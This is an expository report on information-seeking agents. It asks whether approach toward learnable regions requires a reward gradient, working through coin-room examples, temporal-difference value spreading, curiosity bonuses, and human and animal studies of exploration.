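# Does approach driven by information-seeking need a reward gradient to explain it?

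## The question and the ideas it needs

Information seeking is behaviour that an animal, person or artificial agent carries out to learn about its world. A child who opens an unfamiliar box is seeking information, and so is a robot that turns its camera towards an object whose movements it cannot yet predict. Such agents often spend much of their time where there is something to learn, and observers readily say that these places attract them.

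Researchers disagree about what, if anything, attracts an agent to the places it explores. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error to collect rewards. Its usual explanation for movement towards a place is that reward, or expected reward, rises in that direction. Many psychologists doubt that exploration works this way. *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* (Little and Sommer, 2013) describes a split between computational models, which mostly treat exploration as a means to external reward, and a consensus in behavioural psychology that learning is itself the main drive behind exploration.

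The question is whether explaining an agent's attraction to a place requires a reward, or a felt wanting, that increases as the agent gets closer. A weaker explanation might be enough. The agent may choose its moves by how much it expects to learn, or it may just be slow to leave.

### Three rooms of coins

A corridor leads to three rooms, each holding ten coins. At every step the agent either moves or flips one coin in the room where it stands. In the room called Learnable, the agent treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally probable for each coin (a uniform prior). In Familiar, it nearly knows each coin's chance of heads. Its belief is a Beta(18,2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.9 and is what an agent starting from a uniform prior would believe after seeing 17 heads and one tail. In Noise, it knows for certain that every coin is fair.

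The agent spends most of its first hundred steps in Learnable. What explains this, when nothing described so far rewards it for heads or tails?

The total time an agent spends in a room is the number of visits multiplied by the dwell time, which is how long it stays per visit. A large total therefore does not by itself show that the agent prefers to go to that room. Two agents, the lingerer and the chooser, can each make 80% of their flips in Learnable for different reasons. The lingerer enters the three rooms equally often, but stays for eight flips in Learnable and one in each of the others. The chooser stays for two flips wherever it goes, but makes eight of every ten visits to Learnable. Only the chooser shows a preference in where it heads. From here on, approach means movement directed towards a place or object, and does not include staying there after arrival.

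Psychologists often include reward in the meaning of "approach". Elliot, Eder and Harmon-Jones (2013), in *Approach–Avoidance Motivation and Emotion*, found that most contributors to a journal's special section on the subject tied approach motivation to appetite, reward and incentive. Under that definition, anything an agent approached would count as rewarding, which would settle this report's question by stipulation. Elliot and colleagues warn that such definitions can become circular without independent indicators of reward. They also disagree among themselves, and Harmon-Jones suggests a new definition that separates the tendency to act from the evaluation of the thing acted on. In *What is approach motivation?*, he and his co-authors review evidence that negative stimuli sometimes evoke approach motivation and that people can experience it as unpleasant.

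An older usage, which *Individual differences in response to positive and negative stimuli* traces to the psychologist Schneirla, is based on overt movement towards or away from a stimulus. This report needs that usage, but movement alone reveals little about its cause. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* points out that in animals, an approach response that a stimulus triggers without any learning can look much the same as a habit or a goal-directed action, even though the structures that control them differ considerably. A film of the agent walking into Learnable would likewise reveal little about why it went there.

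### Reward and value

A reward is a number that an agent receives or computes at each step, and the agent learns or plans so as to increase the sum of these numbers. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) sets out the standard formalism. The agent is in some state, takes an action, and gets back a new state and a reward r. It looks for the way of acting that maximizes the expected discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

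The value function assigns to each state the total future reward the agent expects from there. Reward and value can vary quite differently across space. Suppose that entering a room gives a one-time reward of 1, that the corridor leading to it gives none, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. The cell next to the door then has value 1, because the next move collects the reward. The cell behind it has value 0.9, the one behind that 0.81, and so on down the corridor. An agent that always steps to the neighbouring cell of higher value walks straight to the room. It follows a value gradient the whole way, although the reward is zero everywhere in the corridor.

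### What one flip teaches

Four quantities from information theory are enough to describe the rooms. The surprisal of an outcome to which the agent gave probability p is ln(1/p). An outcome the agent thought certain has surprisal 0, and less probable outcomes have higher surprisal. Entropy is the average surprisal, H = Σ p ln(1/p), and it measures how unpredictable the outcome is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A coin toss to which the agent gives even odds has entropy ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

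The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, over the same possibilities: D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q). It is zero when P and Q are identical and increases as they differ more. If P is what the agent believes after an observation and Q is what it believed before, the divergence measures how much the observation changed the agent's beliefs.

Expected information gain is the average of that movement over the outcomes the agent thinks possible, calculated before it acts. It equals the reduction in uncertainty that the agent expects from the action. Before the first flip in Learnable, the agent's belief about the bias θ is flat, with density 1 everywhere. A head changes the density to 2θ. The divergence between the two is the integral of 2θ ln(2θ) from 0 to 1, which is ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.193 nats. A tail changes the density to 2(1 − θ) and gives the same divergence,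 so the expected information gain from the flip is also about 0.193 nats.

There is a second route to the same figure, and it is more instructive. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearrange the expected gain as a difference between two entropies:

gain = (entropy of the agent's overall prediction) − (average entropy the outcome would have if the agent knew the bias)

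In Learnable, the agent's overall prediction is even odds, which has an entropy of ln 2 nats. If the agent knew the bias, its remaining uncertainty would be small for a lopsided coin and large for a fair one, averaging exactly half a nat over all biases. The difference is again 0.193 nats. Houlsby and colleagues read the formula as a search for disagreement among hypotheses. The best question is one whose answer the agent is unsure of overall, but would predict confidently if it assumed any one of its hypotheses.

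In Familiar, the agent predicts heads with 90% probability, which gives an entropy of 0.325 nats. Knowing the exact bias would lower that to only 0.302 on average, so the expected gain from a flip is 0.023 nats. Nearly all of this comes from the rare tail, which would move the agent's belief by about 0.205 nats, compared with 0.003 for a head. In Noise, both entropies are 0.693 nats. The agent is as unsure as it can be about the next flip, but it already knows the bias, so the gain is zero.

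| Room | Belief about each coin | Average surprise of a flip (nats) | Expected information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | any bias equally probable | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| Familiar | Beta(18,2), mean 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.023 |
| Noise | certainly fair | 0.693 | 0 |

Average surprise is identical in Learnable and Noise, so an agent that sought surprise would have no reason to choose one over the other. In some reinforcement-learning experiments, agents have settled into watching random noise. *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which no data will reduce. Learnable has both kinds, with 0.193 of its 0.693 nats reducible, while Noise has only aleatoric uncertainty.

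Measures with similar names can give different numbers. Little and Sommer's "predicted information gain" compares the agent's forecast of the next outcome before and after the flip, and leaves out the rest of its belief about the bias. One head moves the forecast in Learnable from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of only 0.057 nats on their measure. Familiar is about 0.001 and Noise is zero, so the rooms rank in the same order as in the table. The rest of this report uses the table's figures, which are gains in knowledge about the coins' biases.

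### Learned and learnable structure

People use "structure" to mean regularity, and two of the rooms could be called regular. Saying that the agent favours structured regions is therefore an ambiguous summary of its behaviour.

Familiar contains learned structure, meaning regularities already in the agent's model, so the agent can predict the coins there well. Learnable contains structure that the agent has not yet learned but could learn by flipping the coins. An agent that sought learned structure, for example by minimising its average surprise, would settle in Familiar, while one that sought learnable structure would go to Learnable, as our agent did. Both seek structure, so "agents seek structure" does not predict which room an agent will choose.

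The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a theory of curiosity on this difference. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he equates the beauty of data, for a particular observer, with how few bits that observer needs to encode it, and its interestingness with how fast that number is falling. Familiar data is beautiful in this sense but has almost stopped being interesting. His extreme cases are an agent that sits in the dark, with a perfectly predictable view, and one that stares at a screen of white noise. Both are bored because neither can improve its compression any further.

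Learnable structure also depends on the agent's beliefs. If one of the coins in Learnable is in fact fair, its flips are statistically identical to flips in Noise, but the agent still expects to gain 0.193 nats from the first flip because it does not yet know the coin is fair. The expected gain falls as the agent learns about the coin, to 0.137 nats for a second flip, and after 17 heads and one tail the coin would be a Familiar coin.

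Computing power matters as well as prior belief. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of the structural information that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, separate from the remaining randomness. Its clearest example is a strong pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output no efficient procedure can tell from true coin flips without the secret starting number. If a fourth room contained such a generator, an agent with the starting number could predict every outcome, but for an agent without it the room would be another Noise. So a statement that a region "has structure" is incomplete unless it specifies the observer.

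### What "reward gradient" can mean

A reward gradient is a reward or value that increases towards a region, so an agent that follows the increase approaches the region. People who argue about whether approach needs a reward gradient may mean any of four things.

The simplest reward gradient comes from a task reward that varies with place. Someone outside the agent sets this reward, and according to Aubret and colleagues, it does not depend on the agent's past experience. If heads paid a penny, the agent would currently expect 0.9 pence a flip in Familiar and 0.5 pence in each of the other two rooms. This gradient would lead the agent to Familiar, which is the wrong room for seeking information.

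An intrinsic reward is a reward the agent computes from its own learning or prediction. Schmidhuber proposes a reward proportional to the number of bits the agent has just saved by improving its compression. Our agent could give itself a reward of 0.193 for a first flip in Learnable and nothing for a flip in Noise. This reward favours Learnable and, unlike a fixed task reward, shrinks as the agent learns.

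A value function can also have a slope. As the corridor showed, value can rise step by step towards a room while reward is zero at every step on the way. Any quantity the agent adds up over future steps, including information, will produce a slope like this. Little and Sommer gave their agents no external reward. They used value iteration, a standard planning method, to carry predicted information gain back from distant states to nearer ones, which gave the agents a slope to climb. Whether this slope should be called reward is disputed, and calling it "value" does not settle the dispute.

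The last idea is wanting, which psychologists also call incentive salience. It is the motivational pull of a cue or goal, and it can be separated from the pleasure of having it. Some writers treat wanting as part of approach. *Understanding health behavior change by motivation and reward mechanisms*, a literature review, equates approach motivation with incentive salience. But wanting is a psychological state, and claiming that it is present requires separate evidence. A planning program can follow a value slope down a corridor without giving us reason to think it wants anything.

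These four can occur separately, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. An experimenter who finds that a value function fits an animal's path has found a slope in a model. The fit doesn't show whether the animal wanted to arrive or whether anything at its destination rewarded it.

### Three families of answer

On one view, reward explains the approach. The agent goes to Learnable because learning is rewarded, either directly through an intrinsic reward or later, when knowledge of the coins brings more ordinary reward. On a second view, expected information guides the agent without any reward, since a rule that picks the most informative move already leads into Learnable. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, shares features with both views because it combines expected information with preferred outcomes in one quantity, expected free energy. On the third view, nothing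 attracts the agent, and it spends more time in Learnable only because it leaves that room more slowly than the others.

Visit counts and dwell times can partly distinguish the possible explanations. An agent that merely lingers at a place fits the account in which nothing attracts it there. Choosing to go there is hard to reconcile with that account, but the agent's visits would look the same whether it was guided by reward or by a forecast of information, so records of where it went can't distinguish those two explanations.

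## The view that information is itself a reward

The corridor outside the three rooms has no coins. An agent three cells from Learnable can learn nothing from any next move. If it compared only the immediate information from each move, it would have no reason to turn towards the room.

Reinforcement learning has long used value functions to handle this difficulty with points and prizes, which also tend to lie several steps away. The best argument for treating information as a reward is that value functions then work for curiosity without modification. Treating information as a reward also puts learning and eating on a single scale, so an agent can weigh one against the other.

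### How a bonus becomes a slope

At each step, a curious learner of this kind acts and uses its internal model to predict what will follow. It compares the prediction with what it observes, corrects the model, and computes a bonus, which is its intrinsic reward for that step. It then updates its value estimates and chooses its next action to move toward higher value.

The update often follows temporal-difference learning, a rule that corrects the value V of one place by using the value of the place the agent reaches next:

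new V(here) = V(here) + η × [bonus + γ × V(next) − V(here)]

The term in brackets is how much better the step turned out than the agent expected. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves its estimate each time, and γ is the discount factor.

The corridor cells are Far, Middle and Near, with Near just outside Learnable's door. Every value starts at zero, with η set to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. On each trip, the agent walks from Far into the room and flips a coin it has not flipped before. It receives a bonus equal to the expected information gain, 0.193, and starts again from Far. The room holds ten coins, so the first ten trips each earn the same bonus.

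| After trip | Far | Middle | Near | Learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.087 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.120 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.117 | 0.148 | 0.172 | 0.193 |

The first trip raises only the room's own value, by half of 0.193, or 0.097. On the second trip Near gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.097, or 0.043, because it now leads to a room that has value. Middle gains value on the third trip and Far on the fourth. From then on the values increase with each cell toward Learnable, and the agent can follow them there from any cell.

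The slope cannot explain the first few trips, though. While all the values are zero, the agent has no slope to follow and has to find the room by wandering. On this account, reward explains approach only once the agent has found the reward or has a model good enough to predict it.

On the eleventh trip, all ten coins have already had one flip, and a second flip is worth only 0.137. The room's value drops to 0.165, but Near is still at 0.173 because the agent updated it a moment earlier from the room's old value. The agent's values therefore lag behind changes in what is left to learn. *MAXINFORL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) points out that information gain and other intrinsic rewards all shift in this way as data accumulate. Practitioners mostly ignore this and treat the bonus as an ordinary reward, which works very well in practice, according to the paper.

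### Which bonus?

The loop does not specify what the agent should compute its bonus from. Schmidhuber's earliest curious agents, around 1990, received a bonus for prediction errors. He soon switched to rewarding improvement in the predictions, and the compression progress of his 2008 paper is a later form of that idea. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan sorted the proposals into three types. In knowledge-based schemes the bonus depends on what the agent can predict, and in competence-based schemes it depends on how well the agent achieves goals it has set itself. In morphological schemes it depends on relations among the agent's present sensations, regardless of what the agent has learned. So an intrinsic reward need not be a reward for information, which matters for the animal studies below.

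Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto added an evolutionary argument in 2009. They searched through many internal reward functions and scored each by how much food an agent ate when it learned from that function. In one of their simulated worlds, food appeared in boxes only in the second half of the agent's life. The best-scoring functions rewarded agents for opening boxes from the start, because those agents already had the habit when the food arrived. Evolution could therefore favour an internal reward for something that has no immediate use.

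Their argument also suggests why natural selection might favour a reward over a fixed habit of approach. The places where an animal can learn something differ from one lifetime to the next, so no inherited route will reliably lead to them, but an inherited reward for information can create a new gradient in each environment. This shows that such a reward would be useful to an animal, but not that any animal has one.

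In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues revived prediction error as a reward in their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM. The agent receives a bonus equal to its error in predicting the next observation, which is first filtered to keep mainly the features that help identify the agent's own actions. A year later Yuri Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation, in which one network is trained to copy the outputs of a second network that is random and fixed. The bonus is the copying error, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks with repetition. Both bonuses take little compute. An ICM agent could get through early levels of *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game's score.

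A bonus for prediction error can also attach an agent to noise, and it does not guarantee approach to anything. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, Hadi's report on a talk by Keller, describes an ICM agent with a swimming body that Keller showed. The agent never went near a ball it could have investigated. It twitched its joints on the spot, which produced all the prediction error its model could handle. The agent had an intrinsic reward but no reward gradient leading to the ball.

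Later methods are mostly designed to reward what the agent can still learn. One approach trains several models and uses their disagreement as the bonus, and another uses the rate at which predictions improve. MaxInfoRL, the method of Sukhija and colleagues, takes the first approach. For each quantity the models predict, it computes ln(1 + u/n), where u is the variance due to the agent's ignorance and n is the variance of the noise. If the models agree, u is zero and so is the bonus, however noisy the outcome. If u equals n, the bonus is ln 2. The sum over all the quantities is an upper limit on the information gain, and it goes into the value function alongside the task reward, so it spreads backwards as the bonus did in the corridor.

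Choosing a weight for the bonus has long been difficult, since a good weight for one task can be a poor one for another. MaxInfoRL adjusts the weight during training so that the agent seeks at least as much information as a slowly updated copy of itself. Sukhija and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks, some of which penalised large movements. Ordinary random exploration often fails under such penalties because the agent learns not to move. MaxInfoRL did best on these tasks, though it required training extra models. This is good evidence that an information bonus helps artificial agents earn task reward, but it is little evidence about animals or people, because no programmer adds a bonus to their rewards.

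By October 2026, prediction error was one of many candidate intrinsic rewards. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 of them, grouped by whether they reward the agent for prediction and learning, for visiting a wide variety of states, or for having control over what happens.

### People in a maze without prizes

Fox, Dan and Loewenstein (2023), in *On the computational principles underlying human exploration*, tested whether people behave as if exploration had a value that spreads backwards. In the first experiment, 418 participants clicked through an online maze of rooms. No choice earned a reward. The researchers asked participants to understand how the rooms were connected, and told them that a test at the end would measure how quickly they could get from one room to another.

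The start room had two doors, each leading to another room. Those two rooms had seven onward doors between them, split 4:3, 5:2 or 6:1. Every route then ran through single-door rooms to a common end, after which the participant returned to the start, for 20 passes in all. People who only evened out how often they used each door would choose the two start doors equally, while people who considered how much unexplored maze lay behind each door would favour the side with more.

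On average, participants chose the richer side 54% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.8% to 56.3%). They chose it 50.7% of the time in the 4:3 maze, which chance could explain, 54.9% in the 5:2 maze and 57.2% in the 6:1 maze. These effects were small and came from only some of the participants. Fox and colleagues separated out those who repeated their previous choice inside the many-door room less often than expected by chance. This group made up 40% to 51% of participants, depending on the maze, and chose the richer side about 60% of the time in the 5:2 and 6:1 mazes. The remaining participants did not differ reliably from chance in any maze.

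A second experiment kept the 5:2 split but placed the branching rooms one, two or three steps from the start. Among the more systematic explorers, the preference weakened with distance, as it should if people discount future information the way they discount future money. The preference was absent at first, became statistically significant by the third pass, peaked, and then fell to a level still somewhat above half. The fall is consistent with a desire for information, which should weaken as the maze becomes familiar. That desire does not explain the remaining preference, and Fox and colleagues suggest that something besides uncertainty was driving people by then.

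The model gives each door an exploration value, which starts at 1 and represents missing knowledge. When someone uses a door, its value falls by a fraction η and recovers by η × γ times the value of the next door the person chooses. If γ is zero, the value after n visits is (1 − η)ⁿ, so it acts as a visit counter. If γ is higher, a door that leads to many untried doors keeps its value for longer. The model reproduces the preference for the richer side, and how that preference grows as the split becomes more lopsided, weakens with distance, and rises and then falls.

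People learned faster than this model. In the corridor table, value spread back by one cell per trip, so an agent learning this way would take longer to form a preference when the branching room was farther away. Fox and colleagues found no sign of this delay. They also simulated TD(λ), a variant that updates the whole path at once, with λ controlling how strongly earlier steps are updated. With their λ of 0.6, the first trip down our corridor would give values of 0.052 for Near, 0.028 for Middle and 0.015 for Far, so the slope would already cover the whole corridor.

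People were quicker than even this variant, probably because, as Fox and colleagues suggest, anyone who has seen both branching rooms once can tell which has more doors. But a person who notices this could decide to go where there are more doors without having stored a value. The experiment supports the claim that some people act as if they had learned an exploration value function over several steps, but it doesn't show that they have one.

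The study supports the claim that information is a reward even less directly, because the reward in its model is zero at every step. All the exploration comes from the high starting values, which fall as the agent explores. Subtracting 1 from every value gives a model in which the values start at zero and the agent receives a negative reward at each step, and its choices stay the same. The participants' behaviour fits a value gradient, but a bonus for learning is only one possible source of that gradient.

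The maze study also calls for caution because the announced test gave participants a practical motive to learn the maze, and the analysis excluded anyone who did no better on that test than a random walk. Fox and colleagues published the study as a reviewed preprint. *eLife* lists it as not revised, and its editors called the evidence somewhat incomplete. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, a later experiment, found that people approach uncertainty up to a point but avoid it when it is very high. A plain bonus for information would produce that pattern only if it were weighed against the effort of thinking.

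### A fish that gives up and tries again

Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, compared several intrinsic rewards with behaviour and brain activity from earlier experiments on larval zebrafish. Experimenters held each fish by the head while a striped pattern drifted past, as if a current were carrying the fish backwards. When they stopped its swimming from changing what it saw, the fish struggled, gave up, rested and then tried again. Recordings showed that certain neurons signalled failed swims, and that astrocytes, brain cells that do not fire like neurons, accumulated the signal until it was strong enough to shut swimming down.

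Keller and colleagues built a simulated fish and trained it with PPO, a common algorithm that uses reward to adjust an agent's rule for choosing actions. Four versions used existing bonuses: ICM, random network distillation, disagreement among models, and learning progress. A fifth used a new bonus called 3M-Progress. In this version, the agent has a frozen model of how swimming works in normal conditions and a second model that it updates in the experimental set-up, and it tracks the mismatch between their predictions. The bonus is the absolute difference between the current mismatch and its running average, so the agent gains when the mismatch rises above or falls below its recent level.

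Only the 3M-Progress agents kept switching between effort and rest as the fish do. The other four settled into constant swimming or complete stillness. To compare the artificial networks with the fish's brains, the researchers matched each recorded cell with the single most similar unit in the network. The 3M-Progress agent accounted for nearly all the variation in one fish's brain activity that another fish's activity can predict.

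This match is less impressive than it sounds. Hadi notes that the fish's brain activity in this task is so simple that two underlying patterns capture almost all of it. The ICM agent predicted about 60% of the neural variation even though it got the behaviour wrong. The behavioural success is also partly due to design. Keller and colleagues chose the absolute value to encourage repeated switching, and they modelled the bonus on what was already known about zebrafish. They also built the frozen memory by training an agent with an ordinary task reward for swimming to a target, though the bonus itself uses only the resulting memory.

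A fish with its head fixed cannot approach anything, so the study tests when an animal keeps trying and bears on approach only by analogy. If the fish has an intrinsic reward, the results are some evidence that the reward is not for information. Disagreement and learning progress, the two bonuses closest to information gain, both failed. The successful bonus does not fade as the agent learns, because the agent compares its new model with a memory that never changes.

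The work on 20 rewards by Kutscher and colleagues, which studied fruit flies walking on a ball in the dark, points the same way. Activity in one brain region predicts whether a fly will next turn left or right, about 8 to 15 seconds ahead, with 66.5% accuracy. The fly's movement in the same period predicts it with 60.5% accuracy. Nine of the 20 kinds of agent never turned during testing or turned only one way. The closest match was DIAYN, whose agents learn a set of distinct "skills" and gain reward when the skill they are using can be identified from their sensations. Its accuracies, 82.1% and 74.7%, were higher than the fly's but in the same ratio. DIAYN rewards agents for behaving in recognisably different ways, not for learning about the world.

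### Approach after the reward has gone

Kutscher and colleagues froze each policy before comparing it with the flies. Reward could no longer influence the agents because they had stopped learning, but they kept behaving as training had shaped them to. Likewise, an agent trained to walk to Learnable would still walk there with its weights frozen and its bonus switched off. This raises the question of how reward can explain an approach that happens without it.

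Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes the general form of this objection. Reward alters an agent's network during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will aim at reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task (in his example, eating pizza) over doing the task without getting reward. We could test our agent by putting a button in the corridor that delivers the bonus without a coin flip. An agent that had only learned to go to Learnable would walk past the button.

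Reward's remaining role in the explanation depends on how the frozen agent chooses its moves. If it consults the values in the corridor table, their slope still guides it, though the bonuses that created the slope are in the past. Training a PPO agent also produces a value function, but the policy alone selects the moves, so deleting the value function would not change the agent's path. Nothing inside such an agent has to increase as it approaches the room. Reward then explains the approach only through the agent's training history, much as past selection explains an inherited reflex.

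Removing what there is to learn distinguishes an agent that is still learning from a frozen one. Suppose someone tells the agent the exact bias of every coin in Learnable after the tenth trip, so that flips there earn no bonus. If the agent is still learning, the room's value halves with each visit, from 0.193 to 0.097 to 0.048, and the corridor's slope soon flattens. An agent with frozen values, or with a fixed policy that ignores the new information, keeps walking to the room even though it has nothing left to learn there.

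*Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent whose training has ended only selects actions, whereas continual learners such as humans keep acquiring goals while they act. The preference that Fox and colleagues measured rose and fell within 20 passes through the maze, so it depended on something current. Training history alone is therefore a poor explanation of information-seeking in people.

A network with a working memory can also change its behaviour in response to new experience while its weights are frozen. The fly policies had a memory of this kind, and it kept running during the tests. If a network like this had been rewarded for information in thousands of different mazes during training, it might have learned to recognise unfamiliar places and head for them. It would then stop visiting Learnable once it knew the coins, even with no reward signal during the test.

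*When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner's conclusion and considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms have reward as their target. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits his essay to algorithms such as PPO that adjust a policy directly and do no planning. An agent that forecasts its own bonuses and takes the route with the largest total is using reward when it turns down the corridor, whether or not its weights still change.

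## The view that ordinary reward is enough

An agent may not need a bonus for information to seek it. If knowing more will help it earn more food, money or points later, an agent that plans far enough ahead already has a reason to find things out. The later test in Fox and colleagues' maze study would give people such a reason.

An agent could explore because it calculates how much reward each piece of knowledge would help it get. A network trained on ordinary reward across many similar tasks may also learn to explore, because exploring led to more reward during training.

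### Planning with beliefs as part of the state

In the corridor, the agent's state was its position. A Bayes-adaptive decision process adds the agent's belief to the state, so "at the door, knowing nothing about the coins" and "at the door, having flipped three of them" are different states. To evaluate an action, the agent averages the reward and the next observation over all the laws it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. When it sees the outcome, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which moves it to a new state. Standard planning methods then apply. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) explains that the agent takes the action with the highest value, so it needs no separate rule for exploring.

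Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, illustrate the idea with a caterpillar. It hatches on a weed, where eating brings a sure reward of 21. Crawling to a neighbouring bush subtracts 5, and one time in ten the bush holds richer food. The caterpillar should stay and eat if later rewards count for little, but if they count for enough it should go and look, because it can stay at the bush for good if the food is richer and return to the weed for good if it isn't.

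The caterpillar approaches the bush although the immediate reward for doing so is negative. It follows a value gradient, and the value comes entirely from food. But the gradient depends on what the caterpillar believes as well as where it is. Once the caterpillar has found the bush empty, the gradient points back towards the weed, although neither plant has changed.

### Two pulls

A slot machine has two arms, and the agent has two pulls. The known arm pays 0.5 on average. The unknown arm pays 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise nothing, and the agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both arms therefore have an expected reward of 0.5 on the first pull.

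If the agent starts with the known arm, it learns nothing, and its second pull is worth 0.5 again, for a total of 1.0. If it starts with the unknown arm, it expects a payment half the time. A payment raises its estimate of that arm to 2/3, so it pulls the same arm again. A failure lowers the estimate to 1/3, so it switches to the known arm. The expected total is

0.5 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1.083

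On the last pull both arms are worth 0.5 and the advantage has vanished, because the agent has no later choice to improve.

With more than one pull left, the agent will give up some immediate reward to learn about the unknown arm. With two pulls left, it should try the unknown arm first unless the known arm pays more than 0.556 on average. With three left, the limit rises to 0.591.

Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as how much the agent's observations raise the expected return of its best plan, compared with its initial beliefs. If the unknown arm pays out, the last pull is worth 2/3 instead of 1/2, so the information is worth 1/6. If it fails, the agent takes the known arm for 0.5, the same return it expected before, so the information is worth nothing. The average is 0.083, which is the whole advantage of trying the unknown arm first.

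Value of information and expected information gain can differ. The unknown arm is the same as a coin in Learnable, so one pull yields an expected 0.193 nats whether or not another pull follows. On the last pull, an agent with a bonus for information would still prefer the unknown arm, as would an active inference agent, whose objective has a separate term for information. An agent with only ordinary reward would be indifferent between the arms.

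In the three rooms, heads and tails pay nothing, so this agent has no reason to enter Learnable unless knowledge of the coins will be useful later. Suppose someone will later pick a coin at random and pay the agent for correctly guessing its next flip. One flip of a Learnable coin raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/2 to 2/3. A flip in Noise doesn't improve the agent's chance. A flip in Familiar yields 0.023 nats of information, but the agent will guess heads whatever it sees, so that single flip doesn't improve its chance either. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the general point that optimal exploration reduces only uncertainty that matters for future returns.

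Psychologists use the Horizon Task to study the same contrast in people. Participants choose between two slot machines whose average payouts they do not know. The experimenters dictate the first four choices, then allow either one free choice or six. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports a link between how people discount future rewards and how they explore to gain information. The ordinary-reward view predicts a link of this kind, because discounting reduces the value of the later earnings that justify exploring.

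The Horizon Task cannot show that people lack a separate taste for information. Researchers measure exploration as the change in behaviour between short and long games. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that this comparison controls for individual differences in how people respond to ambiguity. The comparison would also cancel out any attraction to unknown options that was equally strong in both kinds of game.

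Exact planning over beliefs quickly becomes impractical. With two unknown arms that each either give a reward or don't, ten pulls can produce more than a million histories. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes a planner that reduces the work by sampling possible worlds. Its choices approach the optimum as the number of samples grows. Lidayan and colleagues point out that common reinforcement-learning algorithms ignore the value of information. In their account, intrinsic bonuses help because they stand in for this missing value, and they mislead an agent when they match it poorly, as a prediction-error bonus does near random noise.

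### Learning to explore from reward alone

An agent can also behave as if it had planned over its beliefs without doing the calculation. In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers use many related tasks to train a network with a memory, so that it learns how to adapt to a new task. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) reports that networks trained this way behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent on slot-machine tasks.

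In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed three conditions under which an agent trained only to collect reward should explore. The environment must repeat, so that discoveries stay useful. The agent must have a memory that lasts from one attempt to the next. Training must credit early actions with rewards that arrive much later.

They adapted a language model, Llama 3.2, to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. The tasks were a three-armed slot machine and Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole and earns more for arriving sooner. Each machine or grid stayed the same for a random number of attempts, 30 on average in the main setting. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is the average for random play and 1 is the result for an agent that already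 knows the best actions.

| Setting | Slot machine | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting: 30 attempts on average, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 attempts on average | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 attempts on average | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 attempt | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |

The slot-machine score also fell to about zero when the agent had a memory of only 32 tokens. In the main setting, the agent beat the 0.614 scored by Thompson sampling, a standard exploration algorithm.

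Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration collapses without repetition or memory. Their scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the scores measure reward rather than exploration. If every attempt brings a new machine, no agent can use what it learned on the last one, so even an agent with a strong preference for new arms would score about zero. An agent that immediately forgot everything would too. The low scores show that exploring no longer increased reward, but the agents may still have been exploring.

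The direct evidence that the agents searched is also limited. Rentschler and Roberts tracked movement in a Frozen Lake grid, where agents spent 85% of their first three attempts on the starting square and one neighbouring square. The training data came from random play, so the agents learned from exploration the researchers had supplied.

The most surprising result came when Rentschler and Roberts trained agents to value only the reward from the current attempt. On the slot machine, where this means only the immediate reward, the agents still varied their choices at first and became more consistent with experience, with no appreciable loss of reward. In Frozen Lake the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, still well above random play.

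Planning for later reward cannot explain this. Rentschler and Roberts suggest the agents were doing something close to Thompson sampling, in which an agent randomly draws a possible payout for each arm from its beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The network's value estimates may vary enough with the details of its record to act like random draws. They present this as a conjecture, without an established theory behind it.

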